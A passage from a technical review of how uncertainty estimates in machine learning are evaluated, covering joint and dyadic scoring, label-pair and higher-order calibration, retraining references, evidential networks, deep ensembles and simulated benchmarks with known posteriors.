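| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.996 | 0.88 |
| OASST2 texts | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The two metrics are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, the UQ-C-index had essentially no correlation with how well scores ranked the true risk of error.

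## Scoring joint predictions of several labels

Two forecasters can assign the same probabilities to each individual outcome but different probabilities to combinations of outcomes. Evaluators can score these combinations to detect differences in epistemic uncertainty that don't show up in scores on single labels.

### Two tosses of one coin

Suppose a confident forecaster is sure that a coin is fair, while an undecided one considers every bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2, so they get the same score on a single toss. Their predictions for two tosses of the same coin are different:

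| Outcome | Confident forecaster | Undecided forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, then tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, then heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The undecided forecaster expects repeats because a first head raises the probability of another to 2/3.

If the coins in circulation really do have uniformly distributed biases, two tosses of the same coin match two thirds of the time. The expected log losses on a pair, using natural logarithms, are then

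confident: −ln(1/4) = 1.386

undecided: −(2/3) ln(1/3) − (1/3) ln(1/6) = 1.330

The gap grows with the number of tosses. For ten tosses, the losses are 6.93 and 5.85. If every coin is fair, the confident forecaster has the lower loss on a pair of tosses, 1.386 against 1.445. The score therefore rewards a forecaster's spread only if that spread matches the real variation among coins.

This is a way around the limit on single-label losses, because learners whose second-order distributions have the same mean can still disagree about pairs. If θ is the chance of heads, then

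P(two heads) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var[θ]

The log score is strictly proper for the four possible pairs, so a learner minimises its expected loss only by reporting both its actual mean and variance.

But predictions for pairs of tosses determine only the mean and variance of θ. A forecaster who thinks θ is either 0.21 or 0.79 gives every pair the same probability as the undecided forecaster. Their predictions first differ at four tosses, when they give four heads probabilities of 0.194 and 0.200. In general, predictions for k tosses determine the first k moments of the second-order distribution, E[θ] to E[θᵏ].

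### A joint score for neural networks

A network that is wrong about one input is often wrong about similar inputs too, so the same idea can work with labels of different inputs. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, draw τ test inputs and compare the predicted probability of the whole combination of labels with its true probability:

d(τ) = E[ log ( p*(y₁|x₁) ⋯ p*(y_τ|x_τ) / p̂(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ) ) ]

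This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over random tasks, training sets and test inputs, and lower is better. The true probabilities multiply because the labels are independent for anyone who knows the generating process. For a method that samples M networks with weights w₁ to w_M, the predicted probability is

p̂ = (1/M) Σ_m p(y₁|x₁, w_m) ⋯ p(y_τ|x_τ, w_m)

The joint prediction multiplies each network's probabilities for the labels, then averages the products across networks. Averaging first would treat the labels as independent and discard the disagreement between networks. With a single label (τ = 1), the order makes no difference, and the score is the average regret under log loss.

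The exact reference posterior has the lowest possible score, which is usually above zero because limited data do not determine the generating process. For two tosses of a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, the undecided forecaster scores the minimum, 0.330, and the confident forecaster scores 0.386.

### Ties on one label and gaps on ten

In the Neural Testbed, each task comes from a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which assigns one of two classes to points in a plane. The tasks have three levels of label noise and between 1 and 1,000 training points. Osband and colleagues tuned seven methods on these tasks and scored them at τ = 1 and τ = 10:

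| Method | Accuracy | Score, τ = 1 | Score, τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

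A hypermodel is a network that turns random numbers into the weights of another network. A prior function is a random network whose output is added to the output of an ensemble member. Training never changes the prior function, so members with different prior functions still make different predictions where there are no data.

No method was significantly better than the single network at predicting one label at a time. At predicting ten labels jointly, the last three methods were clearly better, but the deep ensemble, dropout and variational inference were not. Stochastic-gradient sampling had the best score but took orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

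A single network treats labels as independent, so its score at τ = 10 should be ten times its score at τ = 1, or 1.29. The published score is 1.367, which is 6% higher, presumably because of sampling error. That is a reason not to read much into the small differences among the first four rows, but those rows differ from the last three by much more.

### What joint predictions do for decisions

Suppose a player gets 100 tosses, chooses a coin for each one, and wins a point for every head. One coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, but the player doesn't know which. To the player, each coin has a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, so a player who considers only single predictions has no reason to prefer either and may expect 50 points. A player who also considers pairs of tosses will try the unknown coin once and keep using it only if it lands heads, for an expected 74.75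 points.

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove that a method can have a small loss on single labels and still make decisions no better than random guessing. They also prove that a small joint loss guarantees nearly optimal expected reward in any decision problem whose reward depends on the chosen action and the τ labels.

The guarantee holds because accurate joint probabilities give accurate expected rewards for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the joint loss exceeds that of the exact posterior by ε, a standard inequality implies that the chosen action's expected reward is at most √(2ε) below the best action's. In the table above, the single network's ε is at least 0.42, so the bound is 0.92 or more and guarantees almost nothing. At these levels of loss, the support for joint scores is mainly experimental.

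Osband and colleagues tested the link between these scores and decision quality with bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. The programs used Thompson sampling, which draws one network from the approximate posterior and takes the action that network predicts will earn the most reward. After 50,000 steps, the shortfall in reward was strongly correlated with the joint score but not significantly with the single-label score. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) found a similar relationship in a standard set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

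Thompson sampling draws its actions from the posterior, so a method with too little spread explores too little. The joint score also penalises too little spread. A hospital that needs only one good probability per patient might not benefit from a better joint score.

### Why random inputs stop working

Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins with independent, uniformly distributed biases. An evaluator tests two forecasters on ten tosses, choosing a coin at random for each. One forecaster accounts for the relation between repeated tosses of the same coin, while the other treats all tosses as independent. Their predictions differ only when a coin is chosen more than once, which happens in about 4% of tests. Their expected scores therefore differ by only about 0.0025, out of a total of 1.93.

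The same thing happens with neural networks when the inputs have many dimensions, because random inputs are rarely close enough for one label to carry much information about another. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with logistic regression. In five or more dimensions, even 10,000 random test inputs were too few to make the score of a forecaster who always predicts 50% twice that of the optimal forecaster.

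Their remedy, dyadic sampling, chooses the inputs so that they repeat:

1. Draw two "anchor" inputs at random from the test distribution.
2. Fill each of the τ places with one of the two anchors, chosen at random.
3. Score the joint prediction for the τ labels, and average over many pairs of anchors.

In the bag of coins, this raises the difference between the forecasters from 0.0025 to about 0.77.

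Using one anchor would test whether a method relates repeated labels of the same input, but it wouldn't detect whether the method also wrongly relates labels of unrelated inputs. For example, a forecaster who believes that all 1,000 coins share the same unknown bias would get a perfect score with one anchor. With two anchors, this forecaster loses points for treating tosses of one coin as evidence about the other.

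On a 100-dimensional version of the testbed, scoring predictions jointly at ten random inputs separated the methods no better than scoring single labels did. Dyadic sampling separated them clearly, with much the same ranking as in two dimensions.

Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and acknowledge that a method could score well on it but badly on a very large number of random inputs. Two anchors can't reveal a dependence that involves three inputs. Suppose the third of three labels is always 1 if the other two differ and 0 if they match. Every pair looks independent, so a method that treats all three labels as independent gets a perfect dyadic score. This problem doesn't arise for Gaussian processes, because relations between pairs determine the whole distribution.

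### Does the testbed favour its winners?

The testbed generates its labels with random networks, and prior functions are random networks too, so an ensemble with prior functions starts with something close to the right prior. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* describes a method whose prior function consists of networks drawn from the data-generating model. Osband and colleagues had also tuned every method partly on the joint score. Some of the winners' advantage could therefore come from matching the generator well, and they would match other data less well.

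To check this, Osband and colleagues changed the generator's activation function or width without retuning the methods. The joint scores remained highly correlated across generators, whereas the single-label scores were sometimes negatively correlated. This suggests that the joint scores aren't very sensitive to the details of the generator, but every variant was still a random network, so the check doesn't cover other kinds of generator.

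They also tried ten real datasets in 2022, including handwritten digits, wine ratings and CIFAR-10. The methods again did about equally well on single labels but differed on dyadic scores. Their average dyadic scores on the real data had a correlation of 0.94 with those on the testbed.

The real datasets have one label per example, but dyadic sampling needs several. Osband and colleagues treated each test label as certain, so an anchor that appears five times gets the same label each time. This is nearly right for clear images of digits but not for ambiguous images. If a photograph with a true "dog" probability of 0.7 is used five times with repeated labels, a forecaster who knows this probability has an expected loss of 3.05, while one who wrongly claims that everyone would give the photograph the same label, with a 70% chance that it is "dog", has an expected loss of only 0.61.

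Repeating a label adds no information, so the score at one anchor is still a loss on a single label, and the limit on such losses applies. On noisy data, methods score better if they present aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic.

The same concern applies to the most striking result with dyadic sampling. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues introduce the epinet, a small network that takes a random vector as an extra input and adds its output to that of an already trained network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an epinet had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its single-label loss was about the same as that of the network it was attached to. Joint scores can therefore distinguish between methods on a large problem, but independent labels would better test whether the epinet's spread is the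 right size.

### Two independent labels for one input

If two people label the same photograph independently, evaluators can measure the error of a forecast directly. Let p be the true probability of "dog", p̂ the forecast, and y₁ and y₂ the two labels, with 1 for "dog" and 0 for anything else. Then

E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)²

because the labels' random deviations from p are independent and cancel on average. With one label, the corresponding average also includes the unknown noise term p(1 − p). For a forecast of 0.5, each product is either 0.25 or −0.25, so 10,000 pairs give the average squared error with a standard error of at most 0.0025. Pairs of labels can therefore show how far a method is from the true probabilities on average, not just which of two methods is closer.

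Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use label pairs for training as well. Their network predicts one label, then "cheats" by looking at it before predicting the other. An expert who already knew the true probabilities would gain nothing from this. The amount by which the prediction changes gives an estimate of the epistemic variance:

V(y|x) = p̂(y|x) × (p̂(y|y, x) − p̂(y|x))

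where p̂(y|y, x) is the probability of y after seeing that the other label was y. For the undecided forecaster, V is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is exactly the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a network's pair predictions are calibrated if and only if the network is "second-order calibrated", which means that among inputs it doesn't distinguish, the true probabilities have the mean and variance it predicts. If that variance is V, at most a fraction β of those inputs have a true probability further than √(V/β) from the forecast. For example, if V is 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the forecast for at least 95% of those inputs. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues also show how to correct a badly calibrated network's intervals with a held-out set of label pairs, without any assumptions about p*(y|x).

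They compared methods on CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 human labels for each image, and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels. A good variance estimate should match the actual squared error:

| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
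| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair training | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training with Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its variance estimate stayed the same. The epinet, which had the best joint scores on ImageNet, underestimated its error on the ordinary version by a factor of almost five. The comparison favours pair training, because only the pair-trained networks learned to predict the pairs jointly, while the other methods saw the same labels as separate examples. The comparison still shows how large the underestimates can be on familiar kinds of images.

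Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π. When asked about the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the model could state that the digit is even. The confidence score p̂(y|x)/p̂(y|y, x) was 0.53 for this statement and 0.094 for one that spelled out "seven", close to the 1/2 and 1/10 expected from someone with no idea what the digit is. The score can't exceed 1 if the pair predictions are calibrated, but it occasionally reached about 10,000 for malformed answers, so the guarantee doesn't fully hold for the trained model.

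### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs to k independent labels. Its example is a set of X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. This could mean that every scan is ambiguous, or that half clearly show a break that needs a cast and half clearly don't. One label per scan gives an even split in both cases. Two doctors labeling each scan independently would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

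A method is higher-order calibrated if its second-order distribution matches the distribution of true probabilities among inputs that get the same prediction. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence between their true distributions and the mean prediction.

The number of labels needed per input depends on how much of the distribution an evaluator wants to check. Two are enough for aleatoric uncertainty measured by 4p(1 − p), which depends only on the first two moments, but entropy requires more. For the whole distribution, a method that is perfectly calibrated on sets of k labels can still be off by up to c/(2√k), where c is the number of classes. With two classes, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 100 labels per input.

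The number of inputs grows too. To learn the distribution of label sets to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Ahdritz and colleagues' formula asks for the following number of inputs in each group that shares a prediction:

| Classes | Labels per input | Inputs per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | about 12.8 million |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the method worked with much less data. Ahdritz and colleagues recalibrated an ordinary network with half of CIFAR-10H and found that its aleatoric estimates became more accurate as k grew, with a clear benefit beyond two labels.

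As with ordinary calibration, a model can pass this test perfectly while ignoring its input, here by always reporting the overall distribution of true probabilities. Evaluators therefore also need a proper score, such as log loss on label pairs, to reward methods that distinguish between inputs. The guarantee holds only on average over the population that supplied the labels, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs.

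### Work since 2024

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) study how many label pairs are needed to measure second-order calibration with two classes. They add the average error in the reported mean to the average error in the reported second moment, and they estimate the second error using the product of the two labels in each pair. Without further restrictions, the worst-case error in estimating this sum need not shrink however many pairs one collects, because a method can give almost every input a different prediction. Earlier work dealt with this by sorting predictions into fixed groups.

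Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the predictions instead. With n label pairs, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)^(3/2)/√n, and they prove that no estimator's error can shrink faster than 1/√n in general. The same procedure can correct a method's means and variances after training. Both guarantees apply to the noisy predictions, so a user has to deploy those, not the original ones.

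Research on choosing which examples to label also uses joint scores. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses the joint log loss with dyadic sampling at τ = 10 as its evaluation metric. Collecting independent labels remains harder than computing the score. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing can supply several labels per example, as can a large model that a smaller one learns to imitate, but a patient's health outcome happens only once.

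## Simulated data with a known generating process

Real datasets rarely have several independent labels for one input, but a simulation can supply any number. An experimenter who writes the generating process also knows p*(y|x) exactly and can build two references that real data seldom allow. They can retrain the method on many fresh datasets to see how much its predictions depend on its particular training set. They can also compute the reference posterior by conditioning the generating prior on the one dataset the method saw.

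### One prediction and several right answers

Suppose an unknown number f comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner measures f once, with noise variance 1, and gets 2. The learner multiplies every measurement by 0.2, so it predicts 0.4.

Conditioning on the measurement gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Under squared loss, the expected regret of predicting 0.4 is

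E[(f − 0.4)²] = 0.5 + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.86

Retraining requires the actual value of f. If it is 0.4, fresh measurements have mean 0.4 and variance 1, so the learner's predictions have mean 0.08 and variance 0.2² = 0.04. On average they miss the truth by 0.32, which makes the squared bias 0.102. The realised regret is 0, because this particular prediction is exactly right. Other values of f give different results:

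| Actual value of f | Realised regret | Variance over fresh datasets | Squared bias | Posterior expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.102 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 2.56 | 0.86 |

The posterior expected regret depends on the measurement and not on the truth, whereas the variance and the bias depend on the truth and would be the same if the learner had measured −3. However, the realised regret, the sum of variance and squared bias, and the posterior expected regret all average 0.68 over truths drawn from the prior and the measurements they produce.

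A learner who wrongly believed that f had a prior variance of 0.25 would use exactly this rule and report a posterior variance of 0.2. This report is too cautious when judged against the variance over fresh datasets, which is a fifth as large, and overconfident when judged against the posterior expected regret, which is more than four times as large.

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) makes an early case for the retraining approach. It argues that real data allow a test of only the total predictive uncertainty, whereas knowing the true function and the true noise allows separate tests of the epistemic and aleatoric parts. The procedure is to simulate new outcomes many times, refit the method each time, and count at each input how often the method's intervals contain the true function value and how often they contain a new outcome. Counting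 at each input shows whether the intervals are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

Even exact Bayesian inference can fail such a test. In the example, a learner with the correct prior predicts half the measurement and reports a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.39. Over repeated measurements, this interval contains the truth 99% of the time if f is 0 but only 78% of the time if f is 2. Coverage is 95% only on average over the prior. An experimenter who wants to test inference therefore has to draw a new function from the prior each time, as simulation-based calibration does.

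### Evidential networks against retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, turned retraining into a formal target for second-order distributions. Let θ̂_D(x) be the prediction that an ordinary network makes at input x after training on dataset D. The reference distribution is

q_N(θ|x) = P(θ̂_D(x) = θ), for a random training set D of N examples

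or the corresponding density when θ is continuous. In practice one trains the network on, say, 100 fresh datasets and collects the 100 predictions. If they are spread widely at x, a second-order distribution for x should be wide too.

They compared this target with what evidential networks learn from training losses of two forms.

The "inner" form averages the second-order distribution into one prediction and then scores that prediction. Averaging removes the spread, as it does when scoring held-out labels, so more than one second-order distribution can achieve the best score.

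Regression has the same problem. Wizgall and colleagues write it out for the usual evidential regression network, which outputs a parameter ν along with three others. Let V be the total predictive variance. Then one can change ν, and adjust another parameter to compensate, without changing the predictive distribution at all. Only the split changes:

aleatoric part = V × ν/(1 + ν), epistemic part = V/(1 + ν)

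Epistemic uncertainty makes up half of the network's predicted total when ν = 1 and a tenth when ν = 9, but the likelihood of the training labels is the same in both cases. For counts, where a gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about a Poisson rate, the best solution is unique, but it is the one that best fits the spread of the counts and need not match the reference distribution.

The "outer" form scores each possible prediction separately and averages the scores. Jürgens and colleagues prove that, with a convex loss and a flexible enough network, this average is lowest when the network is completely certain at every training input. Bengs and colleagues had shown this for repeated tosses of one coin. The new proof extends the result to networks that take inputs, and to regression and count data.

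Jürgens and colleagues show that adding the usual penalty for narrow distributions is equivalent to fixing a budget for the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points. The penalty's weight λ sets this budget, so the overall level of uncertainty reflects the developer's choice of λ. They prove that for any data-generating process there is some λ and some input for which the learned distribution differs from the reference. This result is weak because it leaves open whether a well-chosen λ would work. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) goes further for the outer form, deriving the optimal distribution explicitly and concluding that it differs from the reference for every λ.

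The experiments used two classes and one input x between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). Jürgens and colleagues trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and built the reference from 100 fresh datasets. The outer form gave very narrow bands around its predictions without a penalty. Adding a penalty widened the bands, but they were still far from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. None of the six values of λ tested, from 0 to 0.5, brought the learned distributions close to the reference. A regression experiment on the curve x³ gave similar results.

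They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. With the inner form, the second-order distributions varied greatly between networks. With the outer form, the networks kept becoming more certain throughout training, up to 15,000 epochs.

Jürgens and colleagues caution that the reference distribution is not necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. The measurement example suggests that the reference distribution also leaves out bias. A learner that ignores the data and always predicts 0 makes the same prediction on every fresh dataset, so its reference distribution has no spread, however wrong the prediction is. The exact Bayesian learner reports a variance of 0.5, but its predictions have a variance of only 0.25 over fresh measurements, so it does not match its reference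 either. The other 0.25 is its average squared bias.

The distance from the reference is therefore inconclusive evidence against evidential networks. The dependence of their uncertainty estimates on the starting weights and the length of training is much stronger evidence, because epistemic uncertainty, under any reasonable definition, should not change that much when the data stay the same. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the estimates have no quantitative meaning but may still rank inputs usefully, which would explain why these networks often detect unfamiliar inputs well.

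### What the members of a deep ensemble share

To separate the effect of the training data from that of the random seed, Jiménez and colleagues added the seed to the reference distribution. If f̂ is the prediction at an input, D the dataset and γ the seed, then

Var[f̂] = E_D[Var_γ(f̂ | D)] + Var_D(E_γ[f̂ | D])

The first term is the variation between seeds on the same data, and the second is the variation between datasets that remains after averaging over seeds. A deep ensemble's variance estimates Var_γ(f̂ | D) for the one dataset it has. Adding members makes this estimate more precise, but it still leaves out the second term.

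They used the synthetic curve mentioned earlier, whose left side is nearly free of noise but hard to learn. For the reference, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The table shows the average epistemic variance that each method reported and the square of the method's average bias. I computed the squares from their figures, and each is a lower bound on the method's average squared bias.

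| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Squared average bias, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Squared average bias, 500 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
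| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |

The first five methods below the reference understated the variance with 100 examples, and the bias they left out was larger than the variance they reported. The bootstrap ensemble reported slightly less variance than the deep ensemble, although it trains each member on a random 60% of the data and so might be expected to capture the variation between datasets.

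The deep ensemble's omission of variation between datasets does not fully explain its shortfall. Jiménez and colleagues found that variation between seeds exceeded variation between datasets at almost all inputs, so the variance of an ensemble that captured all of the seed variation should be at least about half of the reference variance. This ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference with 100 examples and a third with 500. Differences in training length between the two sets of networks may have contributed.

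Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is risky as general advice, as the last two rows of the table show. With 100 examples, HMC's estimate was over 50 times the reference variance, and its noise estimates were also far off. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the data-generating process. The sampler drew only 200 samples in its main step, so these results are weak evidence about the exact posterior.

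They also approximated the retraining reference on real data, which is possible when there is far more data than the network needs. They made 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips from 1.2 million New York taxi trips and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the trip's duration. The total variance was 0.0129 on average, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave a variance of 0.0083, which is fairly close to the seed part but about a third below the total. It understated the total for about 80% of trips according to the text, or 70% according to a figure caption.

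Deep ensembles omit, by design, a term that makes up only about a quarter of the variance here, though its size depends on the problem. The bias also cannot be estimated from the subsets, because nobody knows the true average duration of a given trip.

### How bias passes for noise

The deep ensemble on the synthetic curve treated its own systematic error as noise. This follows from the usual way of training a network that outputs both a mean μ̂ and a variance s. If the true mean at some input is μ and the true noise variance is σ², the expected loss there is

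E[(y − μ̂)²]/(2s) + ½ log s

For a fixed μ̂, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = E[(y − μ̂)²] = σ² + (μ − μ̂)²

Because the noise has mean zero, the network's predicted noise variance is trained toward the true noise variance plus the squared error of its mean prediction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the mean prediction is off by 0.5, the predicted noise variance is 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from bias. If all ensemble members make the same error, their means agree and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero.

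A test on held-out labels would not reveal the mistake. The reported 0.26 equals the expected squared error at that input, so no other variance would get a better score for the same mean. Only someone who knows σ² or μ can tell that the split is wrong.

The derivation assumes that the network has not memorised its training labels. A network that fits the noise in its training data has residuals that are too small and learns a noise variance that is too low. Both errors can occur in one network at different inputs.

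On the hard side of the synthetic curve, the ensemble's noise estimate stayed too high as the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples, while its epistemic estimate fell. The problem was milder on the taxi data. Jiménez and colleagues approximated the true noise with five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. The noise estimates of the ensemble trained on 1% of the trips were further from this approximation where its bias was larger. But averaged over all test trips, the ensemble's noise variance was 0.1222, close to the approximation's 0.1218. Since bias can only raise the noise estimate, either the bias was small for most trips or something else, such as overfitting, lowered the estimate on other trips.

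### Tasks with a known posterior

Retraining averages over datasets that the model was not trained on. If one training set has many points near an input and another has none, the variance over fresh datasets at that input is the same for both, although a model trained on the second set should have higher uncertainty there. Wizgall and colleagues object to reference values computed by retraining for this reason, and their benchmark conditions on the actual training set.

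Let m be the mean of the reference posterior at an input, v its variance, and â the method's prediction. Under squared loss, the epistemic uncertainty that they use as the target is

E[(f − â)²] = v + (m − â)²

As described earlier, this adds the posterior spread to the deployment gap, and only the gap depends on the method. In the measurement example, the spread is 0.5 and the gap is 0.36. Log loss splits similarly into the mutual information under the reference posterior and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that posterior's average prediction to the method's.

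To build tasks for which v and m are known, they took the inputs of 13 real tables, including data on wine, concrete, diamonds and bicycle hire, and replaced the recorded outcomes with simulated ones:

1. They drew a function from one of three priors: a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees, or a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units.
2. They added normally distributed noise with a known variance. It was constant, rose smoothly, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary.
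3. They chose between 336 and 4,771 training inputs, depending on the table. These either covered the whole range of the data or left out the fifth of the rows furthest from the centre.
4. They conditioned the same prior on the resulting training set and stored 1,000 draws from the posterior.

This makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, and they repeated each with ten seeds. For the Gaussian process, the last step has an exact formula:

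m(x) = k_xᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ k_x

K contains the prior covariances between the training inputs, k_x contains those between x and the training inputs, and Σ contains the noise variances. These formulas assume a prior mean of zero. For a single measurement of 2, with all covariances and the noise variance equal to 1, they give the example's mean of 1 and variance of 0.5.

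The other two priors require long sampling runs, so the reference could be wrong if a run had not converged. Wizgall and colleagues therefore used simulation-based calibration and found that, for all three priors, the rank histograms were flat. The 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time. Draws that ignored the data could pass both checks, so the researchers also compared the posterior means with the true functions and found median correlations of at least 0.94. These checks are much stronger than any available for the HMC reference on CIFAR-10, because here the truth is known and the networks are small.

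### What the methods' estimates track

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, including linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each on the log loss of its total predictive distribution, so the tuning did not reward a correct split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Across methods, the average rank correlation between the estimates and the target ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two methods that agreed best with both targets were a variational Gaussian process with a second process for the noise and a distance-preserving network with a Gaussian-process output layer. The evidential network and a method called DEUP did worst on epistemic uncertainty.

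For every method, the epistemic estimates tracked the posterior variance better than they tracked the full target. This is expected because most methods report some kind of spread and have no information about their own deployment gap. A method with access to the gap at an input, including its direction, would use it to correct its prediction.

DEUP is meant to avoid this problem by training a second model to predict the first one's errors on new data. Jiménez and colleagues say that methods that predict the loss are robust to bias. DEUP still ranked in the bottom two in this benchmark, so a sound definition of what to estimate evidently does not guarantee a good estimate.

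The full target also differs between methods, because each has its own deployment gap. If a method predicts badly, its target consists largely of errors it cannot detect. Part of the difference in scores between the best and worst methods may therefore reflect prediction quality rather than the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Comparing methods on the posterior variance avoids this problem but leaves out their bias. The rank correlations also don't depend on scale, so a method that reported a thousandth of the correct variance everywhere would score a perfect 1.

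A known posterior can also show how strongly the two kinds of uncertainty should be related. Some researchers have treated a high correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates as a sign that it fails to separate them. But noisy observations reveal less about the function, so epistemic uncertainty should tend to be higher where there is more noise. In these tasks, the true noise and the posterior variance have an average rank correlation of 0.42. Wizgall and colleagues subtract the true correlation from the correlation between each method's own estimates:

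| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, if the target is posterior variance | Excess, if the target includes the deployment gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees with evidential outputs | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Distance-preserving network | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
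| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

The deep ensemble's epistemic and noise estimates are slightly too independent under one definition and slightly too closely related under the other. Only the boosted trees are clearly wrong under both definitions, because their epistemic estimate contained no information about the order of the inputs beyond what the noise estimate already provided.

### Red wine and white wine

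Wizgall and colleagues also compared their benchmark with a common practical test, detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained the methods on the chemical measurements of white wines, with simulated outcomes as before, and used the epistemic estimates to distinguish red wines from held-out white wines.

Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, so distance from the training data is enough to separate them with an AUROC of 0.98. To remove this shortcut, they selected red and white wines at matching distances from the centre of the training data, about 134 of each. They then used Kendall's W to measure how well each ranking of the methods agreed with the benchmark ranking. For two rankings, W is 1 if they are identical and 0.5 if they are unrelated.

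| Target used for the benchmark ranking | W, all wines | W, distance-matched wines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior expected regret | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Posterior variance | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Realised regret | 0.84 | 0.53 |

A W of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.28, down from 0.78 on all wines. Hardly any association remains for the other two targets.

When the functions were drawn from a Gaussian process, the true posterior variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the matched white wines. The deep ensemble's estimate was 1.49 times as high for the reds, while that of the variational Gaussian process, one of the best methods in the benchmark, was only 1.05 times as high. Among the white wines, the variational Gaussian process did better than the ensemble. With the effect of distance removed, its estimate had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true posterior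 variance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble's. So the benchmark and the detection test both measured real differences between the methods, but on different inputs.

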